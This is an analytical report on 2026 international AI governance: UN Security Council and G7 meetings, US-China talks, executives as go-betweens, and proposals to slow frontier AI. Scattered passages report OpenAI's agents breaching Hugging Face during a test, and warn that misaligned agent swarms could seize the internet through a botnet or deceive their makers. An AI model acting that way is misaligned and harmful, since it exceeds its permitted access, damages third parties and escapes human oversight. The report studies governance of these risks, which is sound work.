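The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of conferences on military AI, known as REAIM. At the first conference, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, signed a general call for responsible use. The United States also launched its own political declaration there, with more specific promises about testing weapons and keeping commanders accountable. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but China has not.

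China also declined the more detailed "blueprint" that about 60 countries endorsed at the second conference, in Seoul. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the closing text, and neither the United States nor China did. Bessent said that when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that November, they agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. If his account is correct, the two presidents privately agreed to something close to what their delegations had been unwilling to sign alongside other countries.

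### The Security Council session of 23 September 2026

The Council had already discussed AI three times. At the first meeting, in July 2023, China warned that AI must not become a "runaway horse" and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, chaired the second in December 2024. The third, in September 2025, dealt largely with AI in war and peacekeeping.

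France, which held the Security Council's rotating presidency, called the Council's fourth meeting on AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, it was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI was spreading expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons, and that this expertise could be used for peaceful or harmful ends.

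Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, came with the most specific requests. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) and Hürriyet Daily News between them list four:

- narrow agreements that every state could support, beginning with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons
- ways of evaluating models, and verifying what they can do, that keep up with the technology
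- common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control
- international reporting of serious safety incidents

The ban is the easiest to imagine as a Council decision. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its members, including the United States and China, from making such weapons by any method, so a new ban would matter mainly for private groups and the companies whose models might help them. The Council addressed that problem in 2004, when it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which ordered all states to pass laws to keep terrorists from getting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A similar resolution could require each government to make its developers block such help, and would not need a world regulator. It would be much harder to enforce for open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards.

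Amodei also promised that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe, and added that the problem was bigger than any one company.

Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke more about who should decide. He said that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone and that governments answerable to their people had to shape them. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, he told the Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable and called for global standards. In remarks carried by Mediafax's *Sam Altman avertizează la ONU asupra riscurilor AI*, he said that safety techniques must improve at least as fast as the models' abilities. He also reminded the members that rival countries had cooperated over powerful new technologies before. His standard on catastrophic risk is strict if taken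 literally, because nobody can show that the chance of a catastrophe is zero. In practice someone would have to choose a threshold, which would raise the same dispute over authority that divided the Council.

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wanted stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents but objected to what he called "fear-based narratives". He saw the greatest danger as an imbalance of power between a few companies or countries and everyone else. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported that he told the Council Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools were more restricted. Plans to improve safety by making every model refuse more requests could therefore hinder defenders, who may need the same abilities as attackers.

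Bengio was harder on the companies, telling the Council that the race between them "is not a law of nature" and that governments should not accept the developers' claim to be trapped in it, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. The executives' position is weak on this point because they were asking governments to restrain a race they were still running. But a company that slows down alone risks losing customers to one that doesn't, so there is still a case for common rules.

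Reuters had expected the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot to brief the Security Council, according to Global Times' *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*. But The Times of Israel counted executives from three companies at the meeting, OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face.

Kratsios then replied for the United States that the risks were no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structures", and that international dialogue must not "drift towards global governance" (dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* has the fuller text). He said governments should share good practice and build up their own expertise. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he cited US measures, including testing new models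 with their developers and coordinating repairs to software flaws. He was open to dialogue as long as each country kept the power to make its own rules. The incident channel that the White House announced two days later is consistent with that condition.

Fu Cong asked for better regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. He said that technology giants should submit to the law and to public oversight, and he promoted open-source models. etnet's *中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026) reports that he wanted states to avoid a military AI arms race and ensure that humans always keep the final decision. Much of the speech attacked the United States without naming it, accusing "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" and forcing other countries to take sides. The emergency mechanisms sound similar to Amodei's incident reporting, but in these reports Fu did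 not propose a definition of an emergency or a deadline for reporting one.

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the UN Security Council that governments could not "outsource to private companies" the duty to protect people. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out his programme of rigorous tests of frontier models, government access to what companies are doing, and better defences for when tests fail. He said the leading companies had already offered such access and that governments should accept it. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants to work there towards a single set of global principles and standards. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI with atomic energy and said the international community "must now regulate" it, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders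 to UN* (2026).

States without frontier companies were also concerned about who writes the rules. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* reported that Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Council that developing countries should not merely receive standards that others had written. Fu's speech was well suited to that audience. The session was a briefing, in which members make statements and do not vote on a text.

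### Do wide forums prepare smaller bargains?

Considerable evidence supports the view that wide forums produce only general texts. The summits in Britain, South Korea and France led only to non-binding pledges, according to WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword* (2025), and New Delhi has not changed that. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, doubts that UN procedures from the age of telegrams can keep pace with AI. Practical proposals have also tended to lose the support of either China or the United States. China stayed out of the testing agreement at Bletchley, the thresholds in Seoul and the military blueprint. The Paris statement was an exception, because it was vague and Washington still refused it over the politics of a new administration.

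Joris de Mooij, who wrote the Center on International Cooperation's analysis, is more hopeful. He sees coalitions of like-minded states, the US-China arrangement and the UN's processes as separate efforts that might eventually come together at the UN. The best precedent for this is the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. It followed a Western promise made in a paper for a conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has some 190 members. That gave the United States a public commitment to point to, though China made its own commitment only to a US president.

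Bletchley is weaker evidence because, although Biden and Xi agreed to open AI talks two weeks after it, their officials had been preparing their own summit anyway. The Security Council session cannot have produced the incident channel, because Bessent and He Lifeng were working on it in New York three days earlier. The two governments' UN speeches were also a poor guide to what they would accept. Fu attacked digital hegemony on the day Xi arrived in the United States, and by the end of the week both governments had published nearly identical passages on AI.

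The wide forums could be most useful now in defining what counts as an AI incident, which Bessent and He have left open. The UN panel has already described one incident in detail. If the panel or the G20 listed events worth reporting, Washington and Beijing could borrow from the list without either appearing to accept the other's draft. Kratsios told the Council that bodies like it should share best practices, and a voluntary list would arguably qualify.

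## Company leaders and scientists as go-betweens

Executives and scientists cannot sign an agreement for their countries, but they can suggest ideas that no government wants to propose under its own name, and they can talk to foreigners without anyone treating the conversation as a negotiation. The same person often does several jobs in the same meeting, such as informing a government about what AI systems can do, pushing a subject onto its agenda, lobbying for a company, or carrying a message from the other side. These jobs need to be judged separately, because a good briefing can come with a self-serving request.

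### Altman's tour of 2023

In May and June 2023, half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman and his colleagues visited 25 cities on six continents. Altman met national leaders including Rishi Sunak in London, Emmanuel Macron in Paris, Pedro Sánchez in Madrid and Narendra Modi in New Delhi.

During the tour, Altman and two other founders of OpenAI, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. The new agency would cover any AI project above a set level of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, demand audits, test whether systems met safety standards and limit how widely developers released them. The founders set the threshold well above existing models and warned against applying such rules to models below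 it, so the proposal would have had little effect on OpenAI in 2023.

That June, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said he favoured the idea but that only member states could create such an agency. The advisory body he then appointed did not recommend one in its final report of September 2024. The scientific panel and yearly dialogue that the General Assembly created in 2025 have no inspectors.

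On 10 June 2023 Altman spoke by video link to a conference in Beijing run by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed research institute. He praised China's AI researchers and said he hoped they would help make advanced systems safe. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so he had little to sell there. But he was addressing scientists, and he did not visit Beijing or meet its leaders on the tour.

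Altman was also lobbying over the AI law that the European Union was drafting. In London he said OpenAI might have to leave the EU if it could not comply, and he withdrew the remark within days. Time magazine then published documents in which OpenAI had asked EU officials not to treat general-purpose models like its own as "high-risk" by default. Altman was asking for a strict world regulator for future systems and a lighter European law for the ones OpenAI was selling. He may have believed in both, but only the European request would have affected OpenAI's business that year.

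### The lunch at Évian

On 17 June 2026, the last day of the G7 summit at Évian-les-Bains, the leaders had a working lunch with the heads of AI companies. Macron, the host, had personally invited Altman, according to Exame's *No encontro do G7, Claude e ChatGPT entram na mesa dos líderes* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the heads of smaller developers from Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Britain and India also came. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and Google DeepMind CEOs push for US-led global AI coalition* lists Scott Bessent, Howard Lutnick and Marco Rubio with Trump on the American side. None of the companies named in these accounts was Chinese.

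Altman also met many of the leaders separately. Ya Libnan's *New global order* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column, reports that the leaders repeatedly told him they wanted the AI companies to be dependable partners. Amodei, Altman and Alexandr Wang of Meta each sat in the chair where a visiting president would normally sit and posed for photographs with Macron.

The leaders had a new reason to worry about dependability. Days earlier, the Trump administration had barred all non-Americans from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had shut the models down for everyone. On his way to the summit, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify", as Kelvin Chan (2026) reported in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*.

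The press did not attend the lunch, but reporters later obtained much of what the three executives had said:

- Amodei told the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". He wanted their countries to cooperate on safe access to advanced models and on rules for trading chips and other hardware that would exclude China.
- Hassabis wanted a standards body led by the United States that would work closely with other democracies.
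- Altman wanted an international forum that would set globally accepted standards for testing, provide impartial analysis of risks, and give governments a place to cooperate.

Amodei's and Hassabis's proposals would organise the democracies first, leaving China out at least initially. Altman's wording left room for China, although according to the Axios column all three men wanted democracies to keep their dominance in AI. The forum Altman proposed was much weaker than the agency he proposed in 2023. In the remarks that became public, he did not ask for inspectors or for the power to restrict a release.

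The two-hour lunch ended without a regulatory announcement or a formal commitment, according to Exame's *No G7, Amodei e Hassabis pedem coalizão liderada pelos EUA* (2026). CNBC's sources said Carney agreed the United States could lead a coalition. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said other leaders had accepted an American lead on standards, though he was not a neutral source. Carney could accept an American chair for a standards body while still trying to buy less American AI.

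The most important guest for the US-China talks was probably Bessent, who negotiated the incident channel with He Lifeng three months later. The lunch gave him a chance to hear the companies' views on testing and risk. In Beijing in May, Trump and Xi had already agreed to start the AI dialogue, so it did not begin with the lunch.

### Dinners, an accord and a palace reception

| Date in 2026 | Host and occasion | Company figures reported or expected | Published result |
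|---|---|---|---|
| May | Xi, Trump's visit to Beijing | Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Tim Cook of Apple | Promise of an AI dialogue |
| September | King Charles, meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland | Huang and other industry leaders | Start of work on principles |
| 24 September | Trump, state dinner for Xi | Altman, Huang and Cook expected | None from the dinner itself |
| 29 September | Trump, White House meeting | Amodei, Brockman, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta expected | Voluntary accord on internal controls |
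| 3 December | White House AI task force | Representatives of the accord's six signatories | Dates for some of the controls |
| 4 December | King Charles, Buckingham Palace reception | Hassabis, George Osborne of OpenAI and others | Ten non-binding principles |

The guest list in Beijing had more to do with trade than with AI safety. Huang sells the chips that Washington restricts, and Apple has long depended on Chinese factories. Stan (2026) suggests at one point in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that Altman also made the trip, but names only Huang and Cook when describing the visit.

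Altman was expected at Trump's dinner for Xi the day after he addressed the UN Security Council. Attending would give him access, but it wouldn't show that he discussed anything of substance with Xi. OpenAI took a modest public position that week, with one executive describing communication between the two countries as a "starting place" (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China*).

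Amodei dined privately with Trump shortly before the White House meeting on 29 September and declined to discuss it, according to Open Magazine's *Trump to Meet AI Leaders as Amodei, Altman Call for Slower Development* (2026). The companies signed an accord that day promising to police themselves. At the follow-up meeting in December, they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

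The best-documented visit to another country's leaders in the last three months of the year was the reception at Buckingham Palace. Before it, King Charles gathered the companies at Dumfries House, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that arranges private policy discussions, then ran confidential talks on a common text. The participants included Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, according to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026).

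Most of the ten principles are general, such as making AI "safe, honest and transparent by design", but some are more specific. One reserves for humans any decision to kill, convict, or deny someone care or liberty, and requires that their approval be more than ceremonial. The text also calls for international agreement on red lines for biological weapons, AI that copies itself, and attacks on critical systems. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that no company formally signed the text, and cites a BBC report that the companies had agreed to the principles.

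The reception may have a diplomatic result because one guest, Andy Burnham, is the British prime minister. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that he wants G20 leaders to ratify a global AI agreement in Manchester in November 2027. He could present to Xi there an idea that American companies helped draft. Hassabis had endorsed Burnham's plan four days before the reception. Burnham would still have to win over the Trump administration, which rejects global rules.

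### The unofficial talks

American and Chinese experts were discussing AI long before their governments were. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a Track 2 dialogue on AI and security in 2019. Its participants have discussed how much human oversight AI weapons need and which targets those weapons should never attack, and in 2024 they published a shared glossary of AI terms. Agreeing on terms matters because the official texts of September 2026 leave both "SI" and "incident" undefined.

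The companies joined in 2023. In January 2024, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva the previous July and October. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation firm, arranged the meetings. Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions sent people, but the large Chinese technology companies did not take part. The White House and the British and Chinese governments knew about the talks. This makes the talks more useful as a channel, but also less independent than "unofficial" implies.

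Scientists run the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yoshua Bengio convened the first with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. They met at the Ditchley Foundation's country house in October 2023, and the foundation counts the meeting as preparation for Bletchley. In Beijing in March 2024 participants agreed on a list of things that no AI system should do:

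- copy or improve itself without human approval
- seek power
- help to build weapons of mass destruction
- carry out serious cyberattacks on its own
- deceive its makers about its abilities or aims

The group met again in Venice later that year and proposed that governments agree on how to prepare for AI emergencies, two years before Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel. It met again in Shanghai in 2025.

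Three of the dangers on the Beijing list reappear as red lines in the Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation was involved in both efforts, so the executives may well have got the idea from the scientists through the foundation. This is hard to confirm because the same dangers had become standard in the companies' own safety policies by 2026.

These contacts continued before the September summit. The Financial Times, in an article that the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan carried in Arabic, reported that Chinese think tanks and technology companies had talked informally with American counterparts. Participants said that both sides feared losing control of very powerful systems, and that technological rivalry made it harder to agree on safeguards. On 12 September, during these talks, Amodei published an essay, addressed mainly to Americans, that called for American developers to slow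 down while the United States kept its lead over China. Xiao Qian, a vice-dean at Tsinghua whose institute had taken part in the talks, said that Chinese safety experts were worried and disappointed, and that the essay suggested there was less room for cooperation than they had expected.

In October a delegation from Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, briefed technical staff at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on China's approach to AI safety. It also met technology companies in New York and Washington. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) relays a Politico account in which Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia says American researchers most wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks.

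An American official could not easily ask a Chinese official the first question, because it would sound like an offer, and the administration has rejected a slowdown. A researcher can ask it informally, which is the clearest advantage of unofficial talks. But Concordia can only give its own reading of the answer, because it doesn't speak for Beijing or DeepSeek.

Chinese companies are harder to reach. In July 2026 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai on the first trip of its kind in seven years. Officials and think tanks met the delegation, but leading technology companies refused to. Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*, quotes the commission's vice-chairman, Mike Kuiken, who called the companies' refusal "itself a data point".

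The refusals are weaker evidence about AI safety than they may seem. The commission reports to Congress on China as an economic and military rival, and it arrived as Washington was accusing Moonshot AI of misusing Anthropic's models. A company in that position had obvious reasons to stay away. Analysts told Razdan that Beijing had become more selective in its AI diplomacy, which fits other evidence that Tsinghua academics and Concordia do most of the talking. An American negotiator has to ask a professor what DeepSeek would accept, while an American president can hear from Altman and Amodei directly.

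### What governments did with the advice

Executives have had the most effect when they gave governments information. On 24 May 2023, during Altman's tour, Sunak met him, Amodei and Hassabis. Sunak's office listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed, and two weeks later he announced the Bletchley summit. Prominent scientists were issuing similar warnings that month, so the executives were not his only source. But British policy changed quickly, and the companies also promised to give the government early access to their models.

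The American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 illustrates a possible problem with relying on company leaders for information. Exame reports that the administration acted after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and others passed on information suggesting that the models had flaws that could endanger national security. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also develops its own AI models. Anthropic considers the claim exaggerated. A government that cannot test such a claim itself may have to either act on a competitor's word or risk ignoring a real danger.

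Executives have been better at getting a subject discussed than at getting the answer they wanted. In 2023, Altman's proposal for an agency reached the UN secretary-general within weeks, but the UN then built something else. In September 2026, Amodei's call for a slowdown dominated discussion of AI before the Trump-Xi summit, but Washington and Beijing both rejected it, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. The dialogue the two governments confirmed at the summit dated from May.

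One remark by Bessent hints at a subtler influence. Early in November he said he expected to exchange best practices with China for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Altman had asked for something similar at Évian, with Bessent in the room. However, American and British government institutes had been testing models for years by then, so Bessent could have got the idea from his own colleagues.

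Corporate lobbying has a mixed record. OpenAI had asked that the EU's AI law not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, and Time found that the European Parliament's 2023 version did not. Google and Microsoft had argued for the same thing, so it is difficult to say whose request had an effect. In Washington, the companies have lately asked for more regulation, including binding rules, but have received a voluntary accord instead. Lehane told reporters in September that OpenAI would back several bipartisan bills on catastrophic risks, or "whatever we can get through", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, Congress had passed no new law on the subject.

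The effect of carrying messages is the hardest to judge, because go-betweens who succeed have good reason to keep quiet about it. Both governments knew about the second Geneva meeting, which took place a month before Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to open official AI talks. The companies may have helped to show each side that the other would talk seriously, although officials prepared the summit. By contrast, neither government's account of the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026 suggests that the Americans' question to Concordia about slowing down together reached the two presidents.

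Washington may also need go-betweens less than before. Rubio told reporters on 10 November that the two governments had talked about AI safeguards "at a technical level" and had heard each other's perspective, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*. He had nothing to announce and did not say who had talked or where. Still, his remark suggests more official contact than the two governments have publicised, even if the formal exchange they promised for November did not take place.

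### Self-interest and inside knowledge

Critics in both countries accuse the executives of using diplomacy to protect their businesses. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator, thinks the companies want barriers to keep out challengers, which he called "moat digging". David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), another Axios reprint, that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that only large developers can absorb. The state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit".

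The companies have a lot of money at stake. Two of the three main guests at Évian led companies that were preparing to go public, as Constantin (2026) noted in *AI rivals Altman, Amodei, Hassabis head to G7 summit*. Anthropic was still negotiating with Washington over its blocked models when Amodei asked the G7 to cooperate on access to advanced AI. Any such cooperation would have helped Anthropic sell to foreign customers. In November Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering in history, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

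A motive doesn't show that a proposal is bad, however, and it is more useful to ask whom the proposal would burden. Amodei said at the end of November that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. If he is right that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, the delay is a real sacrifice, although Anthropic chose it and can end it. He also wants outside evaluators inside every leading developer, including Anthropic. The tighter export controls he supports would instead burden Chinese rivals and the chipmakers that supply them. Both kinds of proposal appear in the same essays, and a reader in Beijing has little reason to see the ones that burden Anthropic as generous when the export controls would keep Chinese companies behind.

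In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) welcomes the proposal for evaluators but argues that the founder of a technology company should not make diplomatic recommendations for the United States, especially ones that worsen relations with the country it most needs to work with on AI safety. Huang also faces difficulties as a go-between. The Straits Times reported that he resigned from Nvidia shortly before the Shenzhen summit, amid a scandal over a personal relationship and scrutiny of alleged chip smuggling.

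Executives may also describe the dangers in terms that Beijing does not recognise. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) argues that American safety experts too often assume that China shares their worries. Chinese leaders and company founders rarely speak of AI as a threat to humanity's survival. They worry more about social unrest, false images of political leaders and chatbots that contradict the official position on Taiwan, and they believe that runaway AI self-improvement is a long way off. Chan sees more common ground on cyberattacks. If he is right, an American executive who opens with human extinction is starting with the risk that Chinese officials are hardest to persuade about.

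The best reply to all these critics is that governments need the companies. Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations told CNBC, according to Exame, that heads of state now need the cooperation of a handful of executives to make credible promises about AI. For example, Washington could not have used the incident channel to explain July's breach of Hugging Face to Beijing until OpenAI had traced it.

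The same episode also limits the argument. OpenAI's leaders failed to recognise the attack while it was under way, and outside investigators later reconstructed much of it from the logs. Governments need the companies' records and engineers, but they can get these through evaluators, auditors and a legal duty to report, without accepting an executive's views on China. Altman told the G7 leaders much the same: "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

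## The case for agreeing to slow down

Between July and November 2026, people who build frontier AI published four texts on slowing it down: a letter from employees, two essays by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and one by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. All four start from the worry that AI's abilities may grow faster than people's means of controlling them. They call for pacing (deliberately slowing development so that safeguards can keep up), or at least for the tools to do it. None calls for an immediate halt.

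### What the four texts ask for

The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July, eight days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face breach to its own test. The employees warn that AI's abilities could outrun "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Their central idea, quoted in Reece (2026), is that society "may need the option to buy time". They ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools that can "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". CNN took this as a call to slow down. Fortune (2026) read it more narrowly, as a request for the means to slow down if that ever became necessary, and the letter's wording fits Fortune's reading better.

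The letter's request was modest and easy to support. OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it by the next day, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The software developer Simon Willison later put the number of signatories at 1,324. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. On the day Zhao signed, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

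By September, Amodei wanted companies to start slowing down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is the start of recursive self-improvement, which he says has greatly sped up progress since roughly the summer. The second is the Hugging Face incident. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers couldn't learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones they had, but he argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

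His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the essay describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons at the bottom to a full pause at the top. The third is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

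Most of the second essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is addressed to Congress. It appeared on 30 November and outlines a law for frontier companies only. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its five parts:

- Companies assess the risks of a new frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, as well as at release, and report serious incidents.
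- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and regulators can block training, internal use or release.
- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
- A company that has trained a much more capable model waits 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models.
- A qualified agency sets capability thresholds and blocks models that cross them without matching gains in safety.

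The waiting period is the most concrete of these. During the wait, a company could still use the new model for safety research, and could presumably keep using its older models for everything else. Its staff and outside testers would have two or three months to study the new model before it helped design a successor, and the agency could extend that period. A developer might try to avoid the wait by training a series of slightly better models and arguing that none was "much more capable". Amodei also proposes no figures for the thresholds.

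Anthropic has begun to follow a milder version of the rules it wants Congress to impose. It has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The company also bars each new frontier model from research on its successors for 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest wait it wants Congress to require. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Diario TI notes that Amodei calls these measures experiments, so Anthropic has not promised to keep them.

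Altman and Brockman replied within hours with a shorter and vaguer text, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, they would have to show that people could still monitor what the model was doing.

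OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, or how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely words, so lower is better. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that the essay leaves open where the first limit should lie, who would enforce it and what governments should do. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reprints.

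Neither November essay contains a new request to Beijing. Amodei repeats that Washington should try to coordinate with China while keeping its chip controls, and praises the White House for agreeing to the incident channel.

### Which steps need China

| Step | Who would have to act | If China stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators, later training, a 14-day wait | One company | The company may lose ground to all its rivals |
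| Shared limits among developers in democracies | The companies, with a waiver of antitrust law | The American lead may shrink |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days, power to block models | Congress | The American lead may shrink |
| A ban on AI-assisted biological weapons | Both governments | Chinese models remain outside the ban |
| A joint speed limit or a full pause | Both governments | No joint limit exists |

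Congress looks more likely to act than it did in the summer. The Business Times reports that large Democratic gains in the midterm elections, along with public concern, have improved the chances of a safety law. It is harder to say how much time American action alone can gain.

Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The United States could use some of that lead for safety without falling behind. A six-week delay or a single 90-day wait would easily fit within the lead, but repeated waits add up. Amodei wants an extra year or two, which is longer than the lead he estimates, so by his own figures the United States probably cannot gain that much time unless China slows down too.

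China might slow down even without an agreement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that American restraint would also hold back Chinese companies, since American models would be less capable. This is most plausible if Chinese developers depend on distillation, training one model on another's outputs, which Amodei wants Washington to crack down on. *America First*, a post on the newsletter mtslive, goes further and describes the United States as the only country that can produce a frontier model. If that is true, the United States could set the pace for everyone, but Chinese models' strong benchmark scores make it a risky assumption.

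Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, thinks Amodei's second essay understates the need for an agreement. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research in the United States as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". They disagree mostly about how long safety research needs, and there is no agreed way to estimate that.

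### The choice as a game

Whether it makes sense for the United States or China to slow down depends partly on what it expects the other to do. Suppose each country chooses to slow or to race, and each outcome has two invented scores, the American one first and the Chinese one second. In the first version of this example, racing brings no special danger.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
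| **US slows** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **US races** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If China slows, the United States gets 8 by racing and 6 by slowing. If China races, the United States gets 3 by racing and 1 by slowing. The United States does better by racing either way, and so does China. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 3 each, although each would get 6 if both slowed. Trust doesn't help, because a government certain that the other would slow would still choose to race.

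Now suppose that racing, by one country or both, adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe in which each country would lose 100 points. Each country then loses an average of 3 points unless both slow down.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 6, 6 | -2, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, -2 | 0, 0 |

The United States and China now each do best by slowing if the other slows and racing if the other races. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and it has two stable outcomes, in which both slow or both race.

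In the assurance game, Washington's best choice depends on how likely it thinks China is to slow. If it puts that probability at *t*, slowing gives the United States an average of 6*t* − 2(1 − *t*) points and racing gives it 5*t*, so slowing is better when *t* is above two-thirds. A government needs less trust in the other side if it thinks racing is more dangerous. If a race added 5 percentage points of danger instead of 3, slowing would be better when *t* is above 40 per cent.

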